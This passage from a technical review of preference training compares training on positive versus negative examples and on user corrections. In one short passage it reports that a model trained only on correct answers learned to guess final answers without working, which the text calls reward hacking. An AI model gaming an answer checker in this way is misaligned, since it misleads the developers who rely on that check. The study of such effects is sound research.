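Any change to the policy must therefore lower the log probability of the reference model's answers on average. The log probability of preferred answers often falls, but the identity does not make this inevitable. The average covers both preferred and rejected answers, so the preferred ones can rise if the rejected ones fall far enough. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiments, the log probability of preferred answers rose slightly, by 1.13, when LLaMA-7B was trained on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO.

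### What the derivations leave out

Most of these results cover one prompt at a time, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every prompt. Ren and Sutherland include a term for how strongly a training step on one prompt changes the predictions on another, but they assume that these relative influences stay fairly stable during training. Razin and colleagues treat each text's hidden embedding as a separate adjustable quantity, which removes much of the sharing between prompts. They still find that adding training pairs can lower the probability of a preferred answer that has no obvious connection to them. Experiments are needed to show whether rejecting a tenancy summary also shortens summaries of medical reports.

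The mathematics also mostly tracks the probability of fixed texts, whereas users see newly sampled ones. At the start of SFT in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the average preferred answer had a log probability of about −130, or roughly one in $10^{56}$. No user would ever have received such an answer word for word, before or after training, so a fall in its probability matters only as a sign of what happens to similar answers. In reinforcement learning, each update also changes what the policy writes next, and therefore the next set of negative examples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to one such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and proposes a score that identifies potentially harmful tokens before the update.

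Finally, the derivations assume that every verdict is correct. If a user gives an accurate summary a thumbs-down because the rent was too high, training still lowers the probability of that good answer. DPO's weighting factor can make such a mistake worse. When a pair is mislabelled, the other pairs tend to train the policy towards the opposite order, so the factor stays high and the mislabelled pair continues to have a large effect on the update. In RLHF, a wrong verdict affects the policy only through the reward model's scores, and the derivations leave out errors in those scores too.

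## Experiments that train on negative or positive examples alone

DPO makes one answer more likely and another less likely in the same step, and reinforcement learning rewards some of a model's answers while penalising others. An improvement after such training could therefore come from the positive examples, the negative examples or both. To separate these effects, researchers have trained copies of one model on only negative or only positive examples. They usually use mathematics problems, because a program can check each final answer against the known one. This makes the labels nearly free of error and lets the model being trained write all the examples itself.

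### Learning from mistakes alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem. One version of the training used only the wrong solutions and lowered their probability, while another used only the right solutions and raised their probability. For comparison, the team ran PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that use both right and wrong solutions.

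They scored the models by pass@k, the fraction of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. To estimate it, they drew $n$ solutions per problem, counted the $c$ right ones and calculated the chance that a random $k$ of them would include a right one:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

If a model solves a problem in 16 of 256 attempts, it scores 6 per cent on that problem for pass@1, 41 per cent for pass@8 and 100 per cent for pass@256.

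For large $k$, pass@$k$ favours models whose answers vary. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50 per cent, as does a model that solves every problem half of the time. With eight attempts per problem, the first model still scores 50 per cent, while the second scores over 99 per cent.

The table gives the percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test problems.

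| Training | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 83.7 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 81.6 | 86.2 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 86.9 | 92.4 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 85.6 | 90.6 | 93.6 | 95.5 |

Penalising wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, raised first-attempt accuracy by 12.5 points, to within a point of PPO. Rewarding right answers alone did nearly as well on the first attempt. But given four or more attempts per problem, the model trained only on right answers solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

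On AIME 2025, a harder competition, the model trained on positives alone did better on the first attempt than the model trained on negatives alone (11.6 per cent against 10.0). With 256 attempts, the model trained on negatives solved 53.3 per cent of the problems, the untrained model 46.7 and the model trained on positives 43.3. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the model trained on negatives solved just two more than the untrained model. On MATH, a much larger test, those two models tied at 256 attempts. The results are good evidence that negative training preserves the range of problems a model can solve, but weak evidence that it extends that range.

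### Why positives alone reduce variety

On paper, the two versions of the training have the same goal. The probabilities of all answers to a problem add up to one, so

$$\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; 1-\sum_{y\ \text{right}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Lowering the total on the left raises the total on the right by the same amount. With unlimited samples, both versions would move the weights in the same direction, leaving aside details such as how the loss averages over the length of an answer. The difference must come mostly from using only a few sampled solutions in each update.

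If a model can solve a problem by algebra or by drawing a diagram, and both methods always work, training on negatives alone changes nothing. There are no wrong answers to penalise, so the model keeps using both methods. Training on positives alone makes each sampled solution more likely and everything else less likely, including the other method. On average these changes cancel out. But a batch that happens to contain more algebra than usual makes algebra more likely, so the next batch will tend to contain more of it still. Once the model has stopped drawing diagrams, it can no longer be rewarded for them, so the method is unlikely to return.

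Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation at the level of single tokens. Positive training on one token lowers the probability of all the alternatives, some of which may lead to correct solutions, whereas negative training stops by itself once the model no longer makes the mistake. They also tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. On held-out problems, entropy fell quickly with positive examples alone and stayed close to the untrained model's level with negative examples alone. PPO and GRPO came in between.

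The arithmetic in the previous section showed that probability taken from a wrong answer goes mostly to answers that were already likely, so negative training should work best when the right answer is among them. The results for Qwen3-4B fit this. That model has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and the team trained it with the mode switched off. In thinking mode it solved 94.5 per cent of the MATH test problems at the first attempt, so the ability was already in its weights. Training on negatives alone brought the non-thinking mode to 94.0 per cent, while training on positives alone brought no improvement.

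However, performance dropped noticeably when the team continued training on negative examples alone for hundreds of updates. Training that also included right answers, at a tenth of the weight, did not have this problem and matched PPO's first-attempt accuracy on MATH.

### Problems the model can hardly ever solve

Both of these models were strong in mathematics before the experiment. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, training one set of models on mathematics and another on SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles. In mathematics, negatives alone raised Qwen's score on MATH500, a 500-problem test, from 40.8 to 68.7 per cent, close to the 70.3 from positives alone and the 71.0 from both. On SynLogic, positives alone raised Qwen's score from 1.5 to 24.8 per cent, while negatives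 alone produced almost no gain.

Llama's scores, in per cent, show the same split. The last three tests are sets of reasoning tasks and puzzles, and the training for them used SynLogic.

| Test | Before | Both | Wrong answers only | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| AMC23 (mathematics) | 20.2 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 23.6 |
| SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
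| BBH | 38.6 | 49.1 | 34.2 | 43.3 |
| KOR-Bench puzzles | 2.0 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 12.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that training on negative examples alone works only where a model is already proficient. Llama's mathematics results don't quite fit, because the model gained 4.4 points on MATH500 from negative examples alone even though Wu and colleagues class it as weak at mathematics.

The training algorithm may explain both the rule and the exception. Wu's team used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Both algorithms score an answer relative to the model's other answers to the same problem, by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a right answer's score is proportional to $1-p$ and a wrong answer's to $-p$. By the identity above, right answers then account for a fraction $1-p$ of the average push towards solving the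 problem, and wrong answers for the remaining $p$. Wrong answers therefore contribute half of the push when $p = 0.5$, but one per cent when $p = 0.01$.

Before training, Llama solved about a third of the MATH500 problems but fewer than 1% of the SynLogic puzzles. Wu's team report that early in the puzzle training, the models often solved none of the puzzles in a batch. By this reasoning, training on negative examples alone can help a model that already solves some of the problems, but it can do very little for one that almost never finds the answer, because there are so many wrong answers that ruling one out gives the model little information about the right one.

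The same team also tried rewards that did not favour correct answers, and the results complicate every experiment on Qwen and mathematics. Qwen's MATH500 score rose from 40.8 to 57.5 per cent when they rewarded answers at random, and to 57.0 when they rewarded wrong answers. Random rewards thus produced more than half of the gain from correct rewards, without any information about which answers were right. Training on negatives alone reached 68.7, well above both scores, so the wrong answers did teach the model something, though less than the rise from 40.8 suggests. Llama got worse at MATH500 under random rewards, which makes its smaller gain from negatives alone easier to attribute to the negatives themselves.

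Some of Qwen's readiness may come from test questions in its training data. Given the first 60 per cent of a MATH500 question, Qwen completed the rest word for word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for Llama. Wu and colleagues doubt that this explains the effect of random rewards, because those rewards also raised Qwen's score from 27.2 to 53.6 per cent on invented arithmetic operations, where neither model could complete the wording of any question. Of the tests in Zhu's experiment, AIME 2025 is the least likely to have been in the training data, since the competition took place after Qwen2.5-Math was released.

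### Entropy, length and the starting model

Even within mathematics, the outcome depends on the starting model. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compared three starting models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, improved with positive or negative examples alone and improved more with both.

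Qwen3-8B-Base, a general pretrained model, learned to guess the final answer without any working when it was trained on positives alone. This is a simple case of reward hacking, because the automatic check looks only at the final answer and counts a lucky guess as a right solution. Training on negatives alone eventually made the model produce garbled text. Tang and colleagues think this happened because the training repeatedly took probability away from likely tokens, which made irrelevant ones more likely.

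The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned to write long solutions by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Training on either positive or negative examples alone made it worse, and only training on both improved it steadily. Its answers grew shorter with positives alone and longer with negatives alone. Tang's team suggest that positive training favours the most direct route to an answer, while negative training removes wrong steps without rewarding brevity.

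Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained the same 7B model and got a different result. They calculated GRPO's scores from all the answers as usual, then dropped either the right or the wrong answers before the update. With negatives alone, accuracy on AIME 2024 barely changed, from 55.3 to 54.9 per cent, while the average over four tests outside the training collection rose from 59.8 to 64.7. Training on both kinds also produced an average of 64.7. Training on positives alone lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 to 49.2 per cent.

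The two teams used different problems and slightly different algorithms, but the length of training probably matters too. Mu and colleagues stopped when performance levelled off. Tang's team trained for 300 steps and found that the damage increased as training continued. Zhu's team similarly saw negatives-only training deteriorate over hundreds of updates.

Mu and colleagues conclude that positive examples help a model fit its training problems and that negative examples help it generalise. Their evidence for the first claim is weak. On a sample of the training problems, their 1.5B model scored 59.3 per cent after training on positives alone and 58.1 after negatives alone, but their 7B model scored higher after negatives (71.1 against 68.8). The second claim has better support. When they added distracting text to the prompts, the 1.5B model averaged 45.4 per cent after training on negatives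 alone, 42.4 after both and 39.7 after positives alone. The 7B results had the same order, with smaller gaps.

These studies also differ in how they weight right and wrong answers when training on both. Tang's team got its best results by giving right answers half the weight of wrong ones, while Zhu's mixture gave them a tenth. The weighting makes only a modest difference. When Tang's team ran Zhu's mixture on all three models, it beat DAPO by about one point on average over five tests, with margins of error of half a point to a point.

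Weighting individual tokens had a larger effect, in line with the arithmetic in the previous section. When Tang's team increased the penalty on tokens in wrong solutions to which the model had assigned a high probability, entropy rose. Increasing the penalty on low-probability tokens lowered it. In right solutions, extra weight on each kind of token had the opposite effect.

They then built a method that, early in training, doubles the weight of the most likely fifth of tokens in wrong solutions and the least likely fifth in right ones. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it raised the average over three mathematics tests from 48.3 to 53.2 per cent. Either change alone raised it to 50.8. Training thus benefits most from penalising errors the model was confident in and rewarding correct steps it was unlikely to take.

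### Plausible and obvious mistakes

A wrong solution may contain a subtle error in the last line or make no sense from the start. To test whether this difference matters, Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions. They rewarded it when its final answer was wrong and its format was correct, and added bonuses when a reward model and a judge model rated the reasoning highly. In one example, the reward model gave such a solution 3.34 points, a correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong one −3.13.

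The team then ran DPO on three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The preferred answers were always the model's own correct solutions, and only the source of the rejected answers changed. The design therefore isolates the quality of the rejected answer, which few experiments do. The table gives plain averages of the seven test scores, worked out from the individual results. (The averages printed in the paper are lower because they divide the sum of seven scores by eight.)

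| Model | Reinforcement learning only | DPO with ordinary wrong answers | DPO with wrong answers from a generator trained on a judge's ratings | DPO with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 28.3 |

Only plausible wrong answers helped all three models, but the gains were between 0.3 and 0.6 points, too small to be strong evidence. The harm from the other kinds is clearer. The 3B model lost more than four points with ordinary wrong answers, and its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 32 to 21 per cent.

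Di and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard the wrong solutions are to tell from correct ones. The ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained faulty logic, which is easy to detect. The plausible ones more often applied a wrong fact or theorem within an orderly argument, so the model could reject them only by getting the mathematics right. This would explain why ordinary mistakes didn't help, but not why they did harm.

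The result can also be reconciled with Razin and colleagues' finding that DPO does the most damage when the two answers are very similar, if plausible solutions match correct ones in quality but not in wording. This is likely here, since a different model wrote them.

Another test by Di's team bears directly on user ratings. The team retrained the generator without requiring its answers to be wrong, so some of the rejected solutions were correct. DPO with these solutions lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five mathematics tests from 33.3 to 27.0 per cent. With rejected solutions that were wrong, the average rose to 34.5 per cent, a gain about a fifth the size of that drop.

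### When imitating wrong solutions helps

Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, found a case where training a model to imitate wrong solutions made it better, which suggests that such solutions are useful as more than examples of what to avoid. They took solutions from an open dataset generated by DeepSeek-R1 and made two sets of 19,000, with the same problems in each. Every final answer was right in one set and wrong in the other. They then used SFT to train Qwen2.5-14B, a pretrained model, on each set.

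The model trained to imitate right solutions scored 52.8 per cent on AIME 2024, and the one trained to imitate wrong solutions scored 41.7. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 10.0. The experiment didn't start from exactly that version, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the different starting point is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

The wrong solutions served as positive examples here, because SFT raised their probability. They were also long attempts by a far stronger model. In such an attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens, it splits up the problem, checks results, notices errors and tries another method. A slip near the end makes the final answer wrong but leaves most of this work intact, so the student model could learn how to work through a hard problem from failed attempts. The 11-point gap between the two sets roughly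 measures how much the flawed steps reduced the student's performance.

The benefit seems to depend on the model being trained still having something to learn from the stronger model. When Di's team used SFT on wrong solutions to train three models that had already been through reinforcement learning, each model's average over seven tests fell, by between 0.3 and 1.8 points. A few individual scores outside mathematics rose, including Llama's on ARC, a set of school science questions, which went from 69.8 to 74.5 per cent.

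This also suggests that ordinary negative training is wasteful, because it penalises every token of a wrong solution equally, including the correct steps. Yang's team divided each wrong solution into steps, used a language model and a specialised reward model to judge each step, and reduced or reversed the penalty on steps that both approved. They report better results on mathematics and programming tests than with methods that treat the whole solution alike. Imitating only correct solutions lowered their starting model's AIME 2024 score by 7.5 points, though that model had already learned from many correct solutions.

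A thumbs-down has the same weakness as a wrong final answer because it applies to the whole reply. If a user objects only to the length of a six-paragraph reply about a tenancy agreement, and five of the paragraphs are accurate, penalising every token also penalises the accurate statements.

### From checked answers to human judgements

Most of the strongest evidence on the separate effects of positive and negative examples comes from maths problems with automatically checked answers, and much less comes from people's judgements of chat. The models tested were also small by current standards, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Earlier work on preference training is partly consistent with these results. Mu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tajwar and colleagues, who argued that making poor answers less likely concentrates probability on good ones faster than imitating good answers does.

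These results may not carry over to RLHF. In mathematics, an answer is right or wrong whatever the other answers are. A reward model gives graded scores, and Zhu and colleagues point out that developers often subtract the batch average from these scores before updating the model. An answer that scores 2 is then a negative example in a batch with scores of 2, 3 and 4, but a positive one in a batch with scores of 0, 1 and 2. Removing the negative examples from RLHF would therefore remove different answers depending on the rest of the batch, and some of those answers could be good.

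Human labels are also less reliable than an answer checker, as the disagreements among InstructGPT's contractors showed. Di's experiment with correct solutions on the rejected side suggests that labelling errors can do considerable harm, at least when they are common.

The best balance between the two kinds of example also seems to differ. Zhu's and Tang's teams got better results by giving right answers less weight than wrong ones, whereas KTO generally did best when desirable examples carried at least as much weight as undesirable ones. The source of the examples may partly explain this, because the mathematics experiments penalised mistakes the model had just made, while stored chat data often contains other models' answers. To get the same benefits in chat, developers would need people to rate new answers from the model as it trains, which costs far more than running a program that checks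 sums.

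## Written corrections and rewritten answers

A thumbs-down applies to a whole reply and gives no reason, whereas a written correction can identify the fault or supply a better answer. Suppose the user asks again for a two-sentence summary of the tenancy agreement and gets "The rent is £900 a month. You must give one month's notice to leave." The agreement requires two months' notice, so the user replies, "The notice period is two months, not one." A developer can use this exchange to train a model in at least four ways: have the model imitate a rewritten answer, pair the rewrite with the original, have the model revise its own answer, or use the comment to find the faulty words.

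### What a comment adds to a bare verdict

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much the detail in a comment helps a model fix an answer. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant small errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and programming. One error removed the condition from a database command, so it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. The same model and the smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the faulty answers. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each model fixed.

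| Comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Telling Qwen3-8B only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, helped it fix another 10 per cent of the errors. A full correction helped it fix another 32 per cent. Gemini gained less because it could already find most of the errors unaided.

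With 1,000 comments from real conversations, Gemini's rate rose from 70 to 89 per cent and Qwen's from 26 to 53. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted errors because a judge model assessed whether each revision had dealt with the comment, and it agreed only weakly with a person on real conversations. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.24 on real conversations and 0.81 on the planted errors.

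None of this involved training, because the models had the comment in their context. Training a model to show the same benefit without the comment is a separate problem.

### Imitating the rewrite or pairing it with the original

The simplest way is to have someone write the corrected summary: "The rent is £900 a month. You must give two months' notice to leave." SFT then trains the policy to produce these words in response to the original request. The words about the rent were already likely, so they have little effect on the weights. Raising the probability of "two" lowers the probability of "one", because the probabilities of all the possible words at that position add up to 100%. But SFT treats "one" like any other alternative.

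DPO can also use the mistake, with the rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. The two texts are identical up to "You must give", so their loss terms cancel exactly up to that point. Training acts only on the choice between "two" and "one" and on the words that follow. A light edit therefore focuses training on the error without anyone having to mark it.

However, such similar pairs are prone to likelihood displacement, so training against "one" could also make "two" less likely and some other number more likely. Adding an SFT term for the preferred answer seems a sensible precaution, since it prevented the harm in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment.

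### Having the model write the revision

Few users write out a better answer, but a model can often produce one from their comments. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts. They wrote comments on 100 summaries by InstructGPT and had the model produce 20 revisions of each. For each summary, they used a text-embedding model to pick the revision closest in meaning to the comment, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

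In the tenancy example, the model would receive the agreement, the wrong summary and the comment, and write a new summary. Training would then use only the original request and the new summary, so that the policy learns to get the notice period right on the first attempt.

Human judges preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to those written by people 51 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The judges compared summaries of only 100 posts, which leaves a margin of about five points on each figure, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But the comments clearly shaped the revisions, since 72 per cent of the selected revisions took up at least one point from the comment, against 15 per cent of revisions written without it.

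At the time, this worked only with the largest models. When Scheurer's team asked models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time and the next largest model 8.7 per cent. Qwen3-8B's results on the planted errors suggest that much smaller models can now use comments, although the two tasks are not comparable.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning over both turns improved the revised answer but hardly changed the first one. The policy had learned to make good use of comments, which users don't supply in advance. The team therefore trained the policy to give the revised answer in response to the original request, and weighted each revision by

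$$A_i = R(x,y'_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x,y_j).$$

Here $y_j$ are the $N$ first attempts at prompt $x$, $y'_i$ is a revision and $R$ is a reward between 0 and 1. If two of eight first attempts are right and all eight revisions are right, each revision gets a weight of 0.75. GRPO would normally compare the revisions with one another and give them all a weight of zero, so the policy would learn nothing when the comments had worked best. With the same first attempts, a wrong revision would get −0.25 and serve as a negative example. Training only on successful revisions discards those negative examples, and it did worse in the team's tests.

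Song's team also trained the model to predict the comment. After the faulty summary, it would learn to write that the notice period is two months. This gives the model something specific to learn even when every attempt has failed. Both methods beat ordinary GRPO on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. A judge program, rather than users, supplied the comments.

### Using the comment to locate the fault

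Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the comment without generating any new answer. They run the same model over its old reply twice, with and without the user's next message $o$ in the context, and compare the probabilities of each token:

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,o,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive $A_t$ and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. Suppose the model originally gave "one" a probability of 0.60, but gives it 0.03 when the user's correction is in the context. Then $A_t$ for "one" is about −3. The words about the rent are roughly as likely as before, so their $A_t$ is close to zero and training barely changes their probabilities.

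In one of the team's examples, a user asked for a formal rewrite of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Just" received large negative values. When the user instead changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, the values were close to zero throughout. The method depends on how the model interprets the comment, so it will penalise the wrong words if the model misunderstands the complaint.

A coding agent may write hundreds of thousands of tokens in one task, which makes it much harder to tell which of them to penalise. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a similar technique for the company's coding model. Suppose the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error message and goes on to finish the task. One mistake among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint, such as a reminder of the available tools, just before the mistake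 and computes the model's token probabilities with the hint. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole task.

Matching all the probabilities makes a valid tool more likely and the missing tool less likely. In the tenancy example, it would directly raise the probability of "two". If training penalises only the word the model wrote, the softmax spreads the freed probability across the other words, whether or not they are correct.

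Cursor applied the technique to coding style and communication as well as tool errors. The company creates the hints itself, so this is not evidence that customers' complaints change the model's weights. Its post does not compare Composer 2.5 with a model trained without hints, so it is unknown how much the hints contributed to Composer 2.5's improvement.

### What users write in real conversations

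Logs of real conversations contain fewer usable corrections than one might expect from these methods. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, labelled conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models. After removing offensive and non-English chats, they had 223 multi-turn conversations, 77 of which contained feedback. The table shows the 101 cases of feedback they found, with invented examples for the tenancy summary.

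| What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "How much notice does the agreement require?" | 37 |
| Asks for clarification | "Are you sure about the notice?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and how to fix it | "It's two months, not one." | 18 |
| Points out an error only | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Approves | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Users explained how to fix the answer in fewer than a fifth of the cases. When a user rephrases a request and the second reply is better, a developer can still pair it with the first, using the second as the preferred answer and the first as the rejected one.

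The team then used a language model to extract about 174,000 cases from the whole collection. On the hand-labelled conversations, the model found 58 per cent of the true cases, and only 43 per cent of the cases it extracted were correct. Some of the errors were debatable, but a dataset built this way will contain many ordinary follow-up questions labelled as complaints.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. That rate is probably too high for chats in general, because about two-thirds of the conversations were taken from those where the 2024 study had already found feedback. Liu's team also noticed users praising models for complying with harmful requests, which is one reason they concentrated on complaints when training models.

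### Corrections that suit only one person

"The notice period is two months" is a valid correction for anyone who submits the same agreement, but "You left out the rule about dogs" may be valid only for someone with a dog. If a developer trains the model to mention dogs whenever it summarises a tenancy agreement, users without dogs lose one of their summary's two sentences to a rule that doesn't concern them.

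A corrected answer may not suit the original request, because the correction may add a new requirement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is the right second reply, but training the model to give it in response to the original request would teach it to give vegan recipes to people who only asked for pasta. A developer could still use the correction by changing the request in the training example to "a vegan pasta recipe".

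To filter out such comments, the team asked Gemini 3 Flash whether each complaint should apply to every future user with the same question. The filter kept 47.9 per cent of the complaints, which suggests that about half of what users write in complaint could improve answers for other people. A human checker agreed with 86 per cent of a sample of the model's judgements, disagreed with 7 per cent and lacked the expertise to assess the rest.

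Kleine Buening's method instead filters out comments unrelated to the model's answer by giving them near-zero values. A personal wish is relevant, so it affects training like any other correction. Kleine Buening and colleagues present this as a way to personalise a model for one user, but warn that the method cannot tell benign feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Training on logged corrections

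Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 8,400 answers that users had approved of. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's replies to the original's 78 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen chat answers gave 75 per cent, so most of the improvement came from learning to chat at all. Also training on the answers that users had called wrong, using KTO, raised the figure to 79 per cent.

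Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints is useful. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to users' requests, either from the request alone or from the request and the user's complaint. They then used SFT to train two older open models on sets of 20,000 of these answers. The table shows the results for data from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models. MT-Bench has 80 short test questions, and WildBench has longer and more detailed requests.

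| Training answers | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers revised to meet the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench but the worst of the three trained results on WildBench. Liu's team suggest that the revised answers taught the models to guess at unstated wishes, which hurts performance when a request is already detailed. This fits the pasta example, since the team did not remove complaints that applied to only one user. A reward model also compared the two kinds of new answer on the LMSYS data. It scored the revised answer higher 48 per cent of the time when given the complaint,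 and 19 per cent when given only the original request.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer another explanation, that model judges overlook genuine corrections. They selected planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only when given a comment. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the corrected answer in just 54.6 per cent of these cases, and otherwise called a tie or chose the uncorrected one. The judge seemed to favour improvements in style. Such a bias may well have lowered the scores for revised answers in Liu's experiment, but GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, so the bias doesn't easily explain why scores rose on one and fell on the other.

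Kleine Buening's team got more consistent results by locating faults in old replies. They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and its score on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts rose from 14.0 to 15.5. Training on randomly chosen conversations instead gave scores of 50.7 and 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained over eight points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts.

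Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate the logged replies cut its AlpacaEval win rate from 37.9 to 18.9 per cent. Many of the replies came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The gains from fault-finding therefore came from the users' reactions, not from copying the replies.

### Users who thank a model for failing

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small Qwen3 model (0.6 billion weights) make purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and trained it each night on the purchases a judge had accepted. After a failed attempt, the model tried again with the user's comment as a hint. If the retry succeeded, it became an SFT example, without the hint. It also became the preferred half of a DPO pair with the failed attempt.

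When the judge had access to the true outcomes, the model's test score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work with access to the user's words, it improved for several days and then lost most of the gain.

When the simulated users said plainly what they thought, using a separate model that read only their reactions as the judge gave an average test score of about 40 after two weeks, against 16 with self-judging. With five runs of each, the difference was not statistically significant. Kongsilp then made the users react more like real people and built a second version of the judge. In three of five runs, it misclassified one to three polite farewells on the first night as successes, including one from a shopper who thanked the assistant for trying and left without buying anything. In those runs, the assistant was trained on these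 failures, scored between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered.

A third version of the reader checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict before scoring it. This cut the share of polite complaints and farewells that it classified as success from 15.8 to 1.0 per cent. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though few of their lessons were failures. The cause of the drop is unknown. These runs were learning from only about two examples a day, compared with about 20 when the judge had access to the outcomes.

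Careful reading cannot help when users don't know that the answer is wrong. Someone who hasn't read their tenancy agreement may sincerely thank the model for a summary that wrongly gives the notice period as one month. Kongsilp tested this with a customer-service benchmark in which the customer cannot see whether the agent has changed the booking or order correctly. The agent had failed in 80 per cent of the conversations the reader accepted. The share of test tasks completed by a model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 23 per cent to 4 per cent in 30 days.

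Training on true successes also lowered that model's score, from 23 to 13 per cent, so misplaced thanks may not explain the whole drop. All the users were simulated, and in WebShop the model mostly learned to complete a purchase, not to choose better products. Larger models with real customers may be more robust, but they would face the same problem whenever a customer cannot check the work.

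## Tests of what is memorised from preference data

Suppose a tenant thanks a chatbot for a summary that gives the wrong notice period, and the developer trains a reward model on that feedback. The reward model may then score all summaries slightly differently, which would affect every user. Or it may memorise this one conversation and score everything else as before, which would affect hardly anyone, though the tenant might still worry that the chatbot could repeat the conversation to a stranger.

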